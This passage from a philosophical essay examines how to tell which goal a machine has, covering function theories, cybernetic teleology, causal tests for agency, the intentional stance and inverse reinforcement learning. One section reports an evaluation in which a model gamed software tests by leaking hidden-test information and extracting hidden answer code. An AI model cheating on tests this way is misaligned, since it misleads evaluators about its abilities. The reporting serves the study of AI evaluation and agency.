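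His reply works less well for the water cycle. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that clouds arguably have the function of making rain on his definition, because this helps explain how soil stays moist enough for plants to grow. She agrees that clouds play this role in the cycle, but in another sense they have no function, because they have no purpose. The water cycle also meets Cummins's own standards rather well, since evaporation and condensation are quite unlike moist soil and the explanation depends on how they are connected. Cummins could accept that clouds have causal-role functions, but then having such a function is very weak evidence of having a purpose.

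Millikan also objects that the definition can't account for malfunction. Under it, a part has a function only if it can perform that function. A can opener that won't open any can, even when forced, therefore doesn't have the function of opening cans, and a diseased heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping. Yet these are the cases people want to call malfunctions. Some hearts pump badly or would pump again with treatment, so a defender could say that they retain the capacity under more demanding conditions. Even then, someone has to specify the conditions in which a heart *ought* to pump, because the analysis doesn't.

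In a footnote, Cummins allows that, if we are talking about what designers intended, we can properly say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't do so. He sets designers and users aside because many of the things that scientists analyse have neither, and because in others, such as social institutions and complex computers, the intended and real functions can differ. Ignoring intentions makes sense for an engineer trying to work out what a part of a trained neural network does, since the developers' hopes for the network are no guide to that, but it is less helpful when the engineer has to decide whether the network is broken.

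*Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts that the main aim of functional analysis is to explain a system's present capacities, but suggests adding a constraint based on history. This would exclude the clouds, but it would also require the observer to look beyond what the system can now do.

### Capacities that make a machine an agent

Philosophers have also used capacities to decide which machines are agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate strictly within pre-programmed objectives. Others treat agency as having degrees or dimensions, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) does, on the grounds that agents can differ widely in which capacities they have developed.

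Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scale of agency between two established views. The more demanding is Davidson's view of action, which requires beliefs and desires. Longin adds that these must arise within the system itself, so fluent output that developers have scripted would not be evidence of them. The minimal view requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings and to influence them actively, according to its own norms. Longin thinks that all AI systems meet these conditions. That seems too generous about norms, because he requires the agent to generate them itself but then counts the error or reward that a programmer specified.

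For the middle of the scale, Longin borrows a theory of how children and apes track what others believe without having a full concept of belief. A system at this level would link the movements of things to goals, register where it encountered an object and then act as if the object were still there. It would show this by succeeding at tasks in which somebody moves the object out of another's sight. Longin claims that a machine would need a special design to do this, but the versatility of general-purpose models has made the claim less secure.

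In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the single scale of agency with five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What a high score requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | The algorithm, or behaviour when an outcome loses its value |
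| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | How much help the system needs to get going |
| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without human assistance | Whether a person has to carry out or supervise its actions |
| Planning | Making coherent plans over long periods | The algorithm, the training, or giving up short-term gains for later ones |
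| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that the system can reflect on | Flexible use of beliefs, and tests of reasoning about its own reasoning |

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for the rest. A robot that moved entirely at random might start moving and knock things over without help, but it would not be pursuing a goal. A chess program, unlike a pocket calculator, has goals in this minimal sense, because ascribing goals to it helps us predict its moves.

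The profile is more informative than a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent", and most of it can be tested. However, it describes how a system can pursue goals, not which goals it pursues. Two delivery robots could score the same on all five dimensions even if one takes parcels to their addresses and the other takes them to a thief's garage.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue*, believe that artefacts have real powers in Aristotle's sense, but they deny that a machine can have the power of practical wisdom. Practical wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule, and no further rule determines when that is. In their example, someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day gets the chance to hear a favourite band far from home. They argue that a wise person can judge whether the promise matters more, but that a machine learning system can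 rank such different values only arbitrarily, because it has nothing but its training examples and any rules its developers provide.

The relevant evidence would therefore be sound rankings of conflicting values in new cases. But performance alone could never satisfy Groff and Symons. They point out that a person without practical wisdom may do the right thing through habit or luck, and they could say the same about a machine that judged every case well. Their conclusion rests on the premise that training can't produce the missing power. One might doubt that premise, since human judgement also develops through examples. If they are right, a machine that reliably acts well may still lack the capacity that explains why a wise person acts well.

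### Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's successes

Measuring even a much less elusive capacity requires deciding what counts as exercising it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

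The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

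METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it scores them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then has no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were meant to take 16 hours or longer. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

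The highest and lowest figures measure somewhat different capacities. Scoring cheats as successes measures how well the model can get a task marked as complete by any available means, which would interest someone who has to secure the test computer. Scoring them as failures comes closer to measuring how well it can write software within the rules, which would interest an employer. But it may underestimate that capacity, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the cheats out avoids assuming that the model would have failed those tasks, but the tasks that remain may not be representative.

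METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A time horizon therefore depends partly on the testing conditions, as we would expect from the simple conditional analysis. The cheating shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can find hidden answers, but the same skill could help an honest security tester, so the skill alone does not show what the model was aiming at.

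### The vacuum cleaner

If we use Cummins's method to explain how the vacuum cleaner cleans floors, the suction has a function but the push against the bin doesn't. If we explain how it takes in as much dust as it does, the push also has a function, because it supplies more dust. The method doesn't determine which capacity we should explain. By Aristotle's test, the machine looks more like fire than like a doctor, since its policy is frozen and nothing suggests that it can hold back from a bin. The owner can therefore learn from a capacity account to keep the dustbin out of reach, but the account ascribes no goal to the machine, because the same capacities would serve either cleaning floors or collecting dust.

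## Testing for a goal by changing the circumstances

We can't infer which of two goals a machine has from a capacity that would serve both. How the machine responds to an obstacle is better evidence. If someone slides a chair between a cat and its food and the cat walks round it, we conclude that the cat was heading for the food and not merely walking in a straight line. Behavioural tests for goals mostly generalise this method by varying the conditions and looking for an outcome that the system still reaches.

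### Torpedoes, clocks and snakes

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied this idea to both machines and animals. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Their method ignores what is inside an object and looks only at how its output relates to its input. They classify behaviour by asking a series of questions:

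1. Does the object itself supply the energy? If so, its behaviour is active. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
2. Can we interpret the active behaviour as directed at a goal? If so, it is purposeful. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
3. Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? If so, the behaviour involves feedback, and they call it teleological.
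4. Does the object extrapolate? An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

This feedback is negative, which means that the object's distance from the goal controls its behaviour to reduce that distance. But the corrections can be too large. A light-seeking machine that overshoots gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and may swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with cerebellar disease do something similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. A system can therefore have a goal in this sense and still be very bad at reaching it.

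The classification separates a machine's own goal from its designer's purpose. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed at any particular final condition. People can aim a gun at a target, but they can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo differs from both because the target's position affects the torpedo's course.

The essay allows that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, yet its classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct. The two claims are compatible if the snake needs signals from the frog before the strike but not during it. But then a single strike looks the same as a lucky lunge, and an observer would have to see the snake strike at frogs in several places to tell the difference.

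The line between active and passive behaviour is not sharp either. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post about the essay, points out that we could call a plant passive because its energy comes from the sun, or active because it uses energy it has stored.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor found fault with nearly every definition. He observes that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever other objects move around it. A lamppost in traffic would be an example.

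Taylor also objected to the word "correlation". In its ordinary sense, two things are correlated when they stand in some mutual relationship, and almost every process ends with one thing related to another in some way. A clockwork toy that runs down under a table has used its own energy to reach a definite position relative to the table. Nobody thinks the table was its goal, but the definition doesn't explain why not. He suspected that people who identify the goal of an inanimate thing are tacitly relying on human purposes.

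In a passage from *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that Living Control Systems quotes, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls were guiding it instead of a driver.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a thing with a mind can behave purposefully. The clockwork toy is still a counterexample to the definition, but the answer suggests a better one. The car would turn if the man ran left, whereas the toy would run down in the same place whether or not the table was there. Both can end in the same final condition, so the difference must lie in what they would have done if the circumstances had changed.

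Taylor later accepted the complaint that he had offered no conception of purpose of his own, and gave one in terms of desire and belief. He included tacit beliefs, such as the belief that a chair will hold you, which you may notice only when the chair collapses.

### Persistence, plasticity and independence

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the idea in the following decades. Braithwaite emphasised what he called plasticity, and Nagel eventually required three things of a system that has an outcome G as its goal:

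- *Persistence*: if a disturbance pushes the system off course, the system changes in a way that brings it back towards G.
- *Plasticity*: the system can reach G from different starting points or by different routes.
- *Independence*: the laws of nature alone do not tie the disturbance to the correction. Each could have been different while the other stayed the same, and it is the system that matches them.

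The first two hold only within limits, since a thermostat can't keep a room warm after the roof has blown off.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, attribute only persistence and plasticity to Nagel, and say that on his view every process that restores an equilibrium would be goal-directed. That would follow from those two conditions alone, but Nagel added a third condition to avoid this result.

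| System and outcome | Persistence | Plasticity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl, resting at the bottom | Yes, it rolls back after a push | Yes, from anywhere inside the rim | No, its position on the slope fixes the force that pulls it back |
| Pendulum, hanging still | Yes, once friction has stopped the swing | Yes, from either side | No, the angle fixes the restoring force |
| Thermostat, air at 20 degrees | Yes, the heating runs for longer if a window is open | Yes, from a range of starting temperatures | Yes, the heating could be off while the window is open |
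| Homing missile, hitting an aircraft | Yes, it turns when the aircraft turns | Yes, from many directions | Yes, its fins could point anywhere, whatever the aircraft does |

These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but the third condition is harder to apply than it looks. Once an electrician has wired up the thermostat, the temperature determines whether the heating is on as surely as the ball's position determines the force on it. A defender of Nagel could answer that we can cut the thermostat's wire without changing the heater or the window, whereas nobody can disconnect gravity. But we could swap the bowl for a shallower one, and then the same displacement would produce a weaker force. Whether two factors are independent seems to depend on which parts of the set-up we are prepared to change. Applying the condition also requires looking inside the system for the mechanism that does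 the matching, which the 1943 method was meant to avoid.

### The empty mousehole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems for accounts of this kind. The first is that the goal may not exist. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole even though the last mouse left a week ago. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse to reach or receive signals from. The 1943 definition fails because it defines the goal as a relation to another object and requires signals from that goal.

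Braithwaite's and Nagel's accounts can avoid this problem if we read them as claims about what would happen under certain conditions, such as that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out. An empty hole then only prevents the cat from succeeding, just as tape over the vents prevents a working smoke alarm from detecting smoke. We still need to specify which conditions matter and what the cat is doing now, since a cat dozing by the hole might also wake up and catch the mouse.

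Accounts that rely on inner states can explain this case more easily, because a cat can want a mouse and falsely believe that one is near. Beni and Friston give a similar account in less psychological terms. They reserve the more sophisticated kind of agency for systems that can model the consequences of their possible actions. Such a system's goals are the future states it intends, which may not come about. They conclude that you and I can have goals but the weather can't. This makes goals harder to infer, because an observer needs evidence of the system's model as well as its behaviour.

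Scheffler's second problem is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat that catches a mouse also ends up with fur in its mouth, and the house has one fewer mouse. If the cat reliably catches mice despite obstacles, it reliably brings about the other two outcomes too.

Varying the circumstances more helps to distinguish between possible goals. A pilot can release a hot flare to find out whether a missile is following the aircraft or its heat, and offering the cat a hairless mouse is a similar test. But experiments can't separate two outcomes that occur together in every condition tried, and formal results on rival goals suggest that this is common. None of the purely behavioural versions fully solves the second problem, and at best they reduce the number of candidate goals.

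### Fields and attractors

The biologist Daniel McShea has proposed since 2012 that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it. A bacterium swimming towards food follows a chemical gradient much bigger than itself. If the bacterium strays, it is usually still inside the gradient, which explains persistence. The gradient also covers many starting points, which explains plasticity.

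This account explains some cases in which the goal object is absent. The smell of a mouse can form a field that outlasts the mouse and keeps the cat at the hole. The account works less well for the ball, since a gravitational field is also large and also directs whatever is in it. A defender of the account must either accept the ball as a very simple goal-directed system or find another reason to exclude it.

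Francis Heylighen's 2023 account uses the mathematics of dynamical systems. An *attractor* is a state or set of states towards which a system tends, and its *basin* is the set of starting states that lead there. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, explain that for Heylighen a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the attractor's basin. Persistence follows because a disturbed system that is still in the basin returns to the attractor, and plasticity follows because many starting states lead to the same attractor.

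A ball in a bowl also has an attractor. Heylighen excludes the ball by considering only systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which roughly means systems, such as cats, that need a continuing flow of energy to stay as they are.

### Hiding part of a virtual creature's world

Cool and colleagues tested patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation that has no overt energy variable and so falls outside Heylighen's restriction. Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, the program takes a weighted average of the values around each cell and uses a fixed growth function of that average to raise or lower the cell's value. A few starting patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold together and glide across the grid.

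The experimenters hid cells in some regions of the grid by excluding those cells from the averages and giving the visible cells proportionally more weight. For example, if hidden cells would have carried half the weight around a cell, the visible cells counted double. The experimenters put four creatures in ten environments with hidden regions of different shapes, started each creature in 360 directions and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps.

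Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions, though nobody had designed them to. The most successful, the Orbium, went straight until its surroundings began to overlap with a hidden region. If the region was ahead on the right, it turned left, more strongly as it got closer. Another creature often skirted the edges of the regions, and the fourth usually died when it met one.

To find out why, the experimenters hid a permanent three-by-three patch of cells at each active point of a creature's body in turn. The creature made large turns only after long recoveries in which its shape became badly distorted. The patches that caused the largest turns lay next to ones that killed the creature or destroyed its form. A creature that recovered regained its shape but often not its original heading.

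The behaviour has two obvious candidate goals, avoiding hidden regions and keeping a shape. The results favour the second, because the creatures recover their shape while their heading varies. Cool and colleagues tentatively draw the same conclusion. They named the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but the name is misleading because they explain the avoidance by the dynamics that maintain the creature's shape, with no representation of danger.

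The study covers only four creatures, one kind of disturbance and one size of patch, and nobody can yet predict from a creature's rules whether it will turn away. The measure of recovery is also rather crude, because it compares sorted lists of the active cells' values and ignores where the cells are. In principle, a scrambled creature could count as recovered. The experimenters acknowledge that different patterns can score the same, but report that the measure reliably separates intact creatures from dead, exploded or transformed ones.

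They suggest dropping Heylighen's restriction and placing balls, Lenia creatures and people on one continuum, according to how complex their attractors are. But a few stray active cells in an otherwise empty Lenia grid usually fade away, so the empty grid, in which the creature is dead, is an attractor too. If every attractor is a goal, death would be one of the creature's goals. We need some further reason to count the creature's shape as a goal but not the empty grid, and the geometry of the basins doesn't seem to provide one.

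### Starting and giving up

The Orbium keeps the same attractor for as long as it exists, but animals take up goals and drop them. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. These goals form a network, in which one may serve another, that is connected to how the organism maintains itself. Behaviour directed at such a goal must begin in a way that distinguishes it as an action with that goal, and while it continues it must compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. It must also end in a way that makes sense given the goal, for instance when the organism registers success and moves on, or coherently gives up.

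The third requirement is useful because it gives an observer something to look for when the goal is missing. A cat that leaves the empty mousehole and tries another is better evidence of mouse-hunting than one that just sits there. A thermostat whose boiler has broken will keep signalling for heat indefinitely, and it is hard to say whether this is persistence or just a closed switch.

Barandiaran and Rama apply the requirements to a well-known mistake that infants make. After finding a toy several times in place A, an infant watches someone hide it in place B but still reaches for A. They argue that the infant's behaviour is still goal-directed, and that the mistake comes from poor coordination between goals and habits of movement. Their account can therefore allow for errors, unlike an account based only on where the infant's hand ends up.

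### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the effects of a system's actions, rather than disturbing the system or its surroundings as the tests above do. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that maximises profit fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

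Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

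and if it chooses left it is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The mouse will also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. The experimenter has to repeat the altered trial often enough for the mouse to learn, because one surprising trial gives it no opportunity to adapt.

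The procedure can also distinguish ends from means, which helps with Scheffler's second problem. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, so its goal might seem to be a certain position on the floor. To check, the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random wherever the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion about thermostats than Nagel does. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent on their definition. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The two conclusions are compatible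 because Nagel's conditions are about disturbances to the room's temperature, while Kenton and colleagues' test is about changes to what the heater does.

### An intervention on the vacuum cleaner

Suppose somebody fits the customer's dustbins with hidden catches, so that pushing a bin over no longer spills any dust and only wastes time. The frozen vacuum cleaner fails this test. It goes on knocking over bins every day because its experience can't change its weights.

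If the company fits the same catches in its training rooms and repeats the training, pushing bins no longer earns points, so the algorithm will tend to produce a policy that leaves them alone. The training process adapts, so it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, and regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

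The catches have to be hidden. If the bins had visible lids and some training rooms had contained similar bins, the frozen policy might leave them alone only because it had learned a separate response to lids. A frozen policy could also pass the test if it had a memory. A vacuum cleaner that recorded its last hundred pushes and stopped after enough failures would adapt without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies *in general* fail. The exception could matter for language models, whose weights stay fixed during a conversation while their replies depend on what came earlier in it.

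We can also use the test to find out what the training process is directed at. Suppose the engineers install a device that puts every gram of dust back on the floor as soon as the machine has sucked it up. The floor never gets clean, but the machine still earns points, and the training still produces policies that collect dust. So the training is not directed at clean floors. If the engineers awarded the same points whatever the machine did, the training would no longer favour collecting dust. It therefore favoured collecting dust only because doing so earned points.

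This answer depends on including the points in the list of variables. Without them, the procedure labels grams of dust as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables in the model, and their procedure doesn't determine which variables to include. The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include the company, which would presumably have changed the reward once customers complained about their bins, the larger system adapts towards clean floors. Scheffler's second problem partly remains, since different choices of variables and boundaries still give different goals.

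### How the criterion has fared

The procedure provably identifies the right agents and goals only under strong assumptions. The agents must choose optimally after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to alter how each variable responds to the others. A clumsy learner could have a goal but fail to adapt, and the procedure would then miss it. Kenton and colleagues also note that the procedure wrongly treats a human and a robot as one agent when they pursue exactly the same goal.

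Kenton and colleagues work out their applications on paper. In one, a system that recommends content learns to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Tom Everitt, one of the team, and other colleagues had argued in 2021 that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to the content would change the model and therefore the system's policy. By their criterion, the system could then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. An ordinary diagram of the system doesn't show this, so the criterion is useful for catching errors in safety arguments even when nobody can run the full experiment.

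Later work has built on the idea that agents adapt. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that infers how the world works from how an agent's best decision changes under interventions. For example, suppose an experimenter mixes the mouse's usual arrangement, in which the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, with one in which it is always on the left. If the usual arrangement has a weight of *w*, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9*w*. The best choice switches from right to left when this probability falls below one half, at a weight of about 0.556. Someone who didn't know the usual probability could observe the weight at which the mouse switches and divide 0.5 by it to get 0.9.

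This extends the criterion but doesn't test it on real systems, because the algorithm assumes an ideal source that supplies the best policy for each altered environment, and a frozen machine can't do that. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, both members of the 2022 team, also contributed to a 2024 proposal that measures goal-directedness by how well a supposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. That measure allows for degrees and applies to a finished policy whether or not the policy would adapt.

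### The vacuum cleaner

By the standards of persistence and plasticity, the vacuum cleaner's behaviour is directed at taking in dust, since it does so from many starting points and around furniture. The most informative test would be to put it in a spotless room with a full dustbin. A machine directed at clean floors should do nothing there, but this one would presumably tip the bin over. By the criterion in *Discovering Agents*, though, the agent was the training process, which ended before the customer got the machine, and the frozen machine isn't an agent.

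## Working out which goal the behaviour fits best

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to have a goal is to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as having that goal. A machine that can no longer adapt may still meet this condition. On this view, line 4 of the inference, that E is S's goal, depends on whether E predicts what S does better than rival goals do, and better than a description that mentions no goal.

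### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to whatever the thing consists of. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will do what its designers built it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. The *intentional stance* takes four steps:

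1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings and what it can detect.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

Even a weak player can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen, but hardly anyone could predict the program's next move from the currents in its chips.

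List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's standard that the system should be "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". The word "usefully" excludes a thrown stone, because Newton's laws predict its path directly. Someone who said that the stone wants to reach the ground would have to explain why it takes a parabola to get there, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*.

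Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, applies the intentional stance to AI systems. He counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. He regards this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. However, a chess program can meet the first condition without the second, because it is very predictable from the intentional stance but only at the chessboard. Language models operate in far more settings, but Ward notes that incidental features of a prompt can change what they do, which makes it harder to find one goal that predicts their behaviour throughout.

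Dennett argued in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" that the patterns that make it useful to attribute goals exist whether or not anyone notices them, so things could have goals even without people to make predictions. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. For example, suppose a row of a thousand tiles alternates between black and white, apart from ten mistakes. "Alternating, except at these ten places" is much shorter than a list of a thousand colours, even if nobody ever looks at the floor. Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss something objective, such as the fact that a phone call, a letter and a nod to a broker can all be ways of buying the same shares.

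Dennett accepted that two observers can find different patterns in the same noisy data, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer. List complains that Dennett's account makes agency seem to be largely "in the eye of the beholder". How serious this objection is depends partly on how often different goals fit the same behaviour.

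### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists call the search for the best-fitting goal *inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts with a policy, or with samples of behaviour, and looks for a reward that the policy maximises, whereas training starts with a reward and produces a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped solutions would let machines learn skills from demonstrations and let scientists discover what reward a natural system is optimising.

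The main obstacle is that many different rewards make the observed policy optimal. The most extreme example is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns zero in total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

Other rewards fit for a less obvious reason. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that anyone can add a *shaping term* to a reward without changing which policies are best. Let *s* be the present state, *a* the action and *s′* the state that follows. Let γ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and let Φ assign any number at all to each state. The new reward is

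R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

In the sum of rewards along a path, the Φ added at each step cancels the Φ subtracted at the next. Only the Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. Suppose a delivery robot gets 5 extra points for driving onto a rug and loses 5 for driving off it, with no discounting. Any delivery that starts and ends off the rug earns the same total as it would without the rug points. So nobody could tell from the robot's best route whether its reward includes them.

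Ng and Russell proposed ways of choosing among the rewards that fit. One is to prefer a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible, which rules out a reward of zero in every state. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also added an adjustable penalty that favours rewards that differ from zero in only a few states. These rules are sensible, but they reflect a preference for certain kinds of explanation. The penalty would select the wrong reward for a robot whose actual reward was spread over hundreds of states.

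### A reward and its opposite

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an observer has to infer both the reward and the *planner*, the possibly flawed process that turns a reward into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the planner as a function *p* and say that *p* and a reward *R* fit a policy π when *p*(*R*) = π. To simplify the observer's task, they assume she already knows the whole policy.

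Even then, every reward fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. Their more troubling case keeps the planner's connection to the reward. For any planner *p*, define an opposite planner −*p* that does with a reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π.

One explanation for why a chess player usually wins is that she wants to win and is good at choosing moves that achieve her goal. Another is that she wants to lose and is just as good at choosing moves that thwart her goal. Both explanations predict the same moves, including her occasional blunders.

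Preferring the simpler explanation does little to settle the chess player's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. By this standard the two explanations of the player are about equally simple, since turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs. Simplicity may even favour explanations that nobody would accept. For example, a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, needs hardly any code beyond π itself. By contrast, a believable account of a person has to include the size and shape of her biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

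Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that believable accounts are longer, and they call the claim a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short. The problem with minus signs is still hard to avoid. A household robot that got the sign of its owner's preferences wrong would try to give her the opposite of what she wanted.

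Dennett can reply that his first step is to treat the system as rational, which rules out the reading on which the chess player brilliantly pursues defeat. But this concedes Armstrong and Mindermann's main point, that the observer has to assume something about rationality that she did not learn from the behaviour. They call such assumptions *normative*. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind. They hope that researchers can find a minimal set of them.

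A popular assumption is *noisy rationality*: an agent may choose any action, but the probability of choosing it falls exponentially as its value falls. This allows for occasional slips but not for regular mistakes. A man who forgets his umbrella every rainy day would seem, on this assumption, to enjoy getting wet. Other researchers include particular biases, such as short-sightedness, in their model of how the agent plans, and infer the bias and the preferences together. This works better when the biases they include are ones that people have.

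The other reply is to collect more varied evidence, which helps with some kinds of ambiguity but not others. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity doesn't need resolving. When two rewards favour the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, an observer can tell them apart by watching optimal behaviour in enough environments. More environments don't help to distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, because the two behave identically in all of them. The vacuum cleaner's two candidate goals favour different behaviour in at least one environment, so more varied evidence could separate them.

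### Sixteen to one

Suppose an observer initially thinks the vacuum cleaner's goal is equally likely to be clean floors or dust intake. In a room without a dustbin, a machine with either goal would drive around sucking up dust. Say each hypothesis gives this behaviour a probability of 0.9. When the observer sees it, she applies Bayes' rule and multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. After 100 such rooms, her odds are still even.

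Then she watches the machine in one room with a full dustbin, and it tips the bin over. A machine directed at clean floors might do this by accident, so she gives it a probability of 0.05. She puts the probability at 0.8 for a machine directed at dust intake. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, so this one observation moves her from even odds to 16 to 1 in favour of dust intake, or a probability of about 94%. A customer who trusted the box and started at 9 to 1 in favour of clean floors would end at 16 to 9 in favour of dust intake, or about 64%.

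The hundred ordinary rooms are still useful because they count against goals not yet mentioned. If the machine's goal were to knock things over, it would probably not clean a room with nothing to knock over. If the probability of it doing so were 0.1 for each ordinary room, two such rooms would put that hypothesis behind by 81 to 1. A large amount of evidence can therefore rule out many goals while supporting two others equally, as also happened when an agent was trained to play the video game CoinRun.

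A second dustbin room may not multiply the odds by 16 again. If 0.05 is the chance of a random collision, collisions in different rooms are roughly independent, and two tipped bins make the odds 256 to 1. But 0.05 may instead be the chance that the machine has a faulty camera and mistakes full dustbins for heaps of dirt. It would then tip over every bin it met, and the second room would add almost no evidence. The observer would learn more from a different kind of room, such as one with a transparent bin.

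The probabilities come from assumptions about how competently a machine would pursue each goal. If the observer had known about a faulty camera from the start, she might have put the probability of a tipped bin at 0.8 under both hypotheses, and what she saw in the dustbin room would not have helped her choose between them. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The arithmetic is the same for everybody, but it compares only the hypotheses an observer has written down, and it relies on the competence she has assumed.

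### Agents and devices

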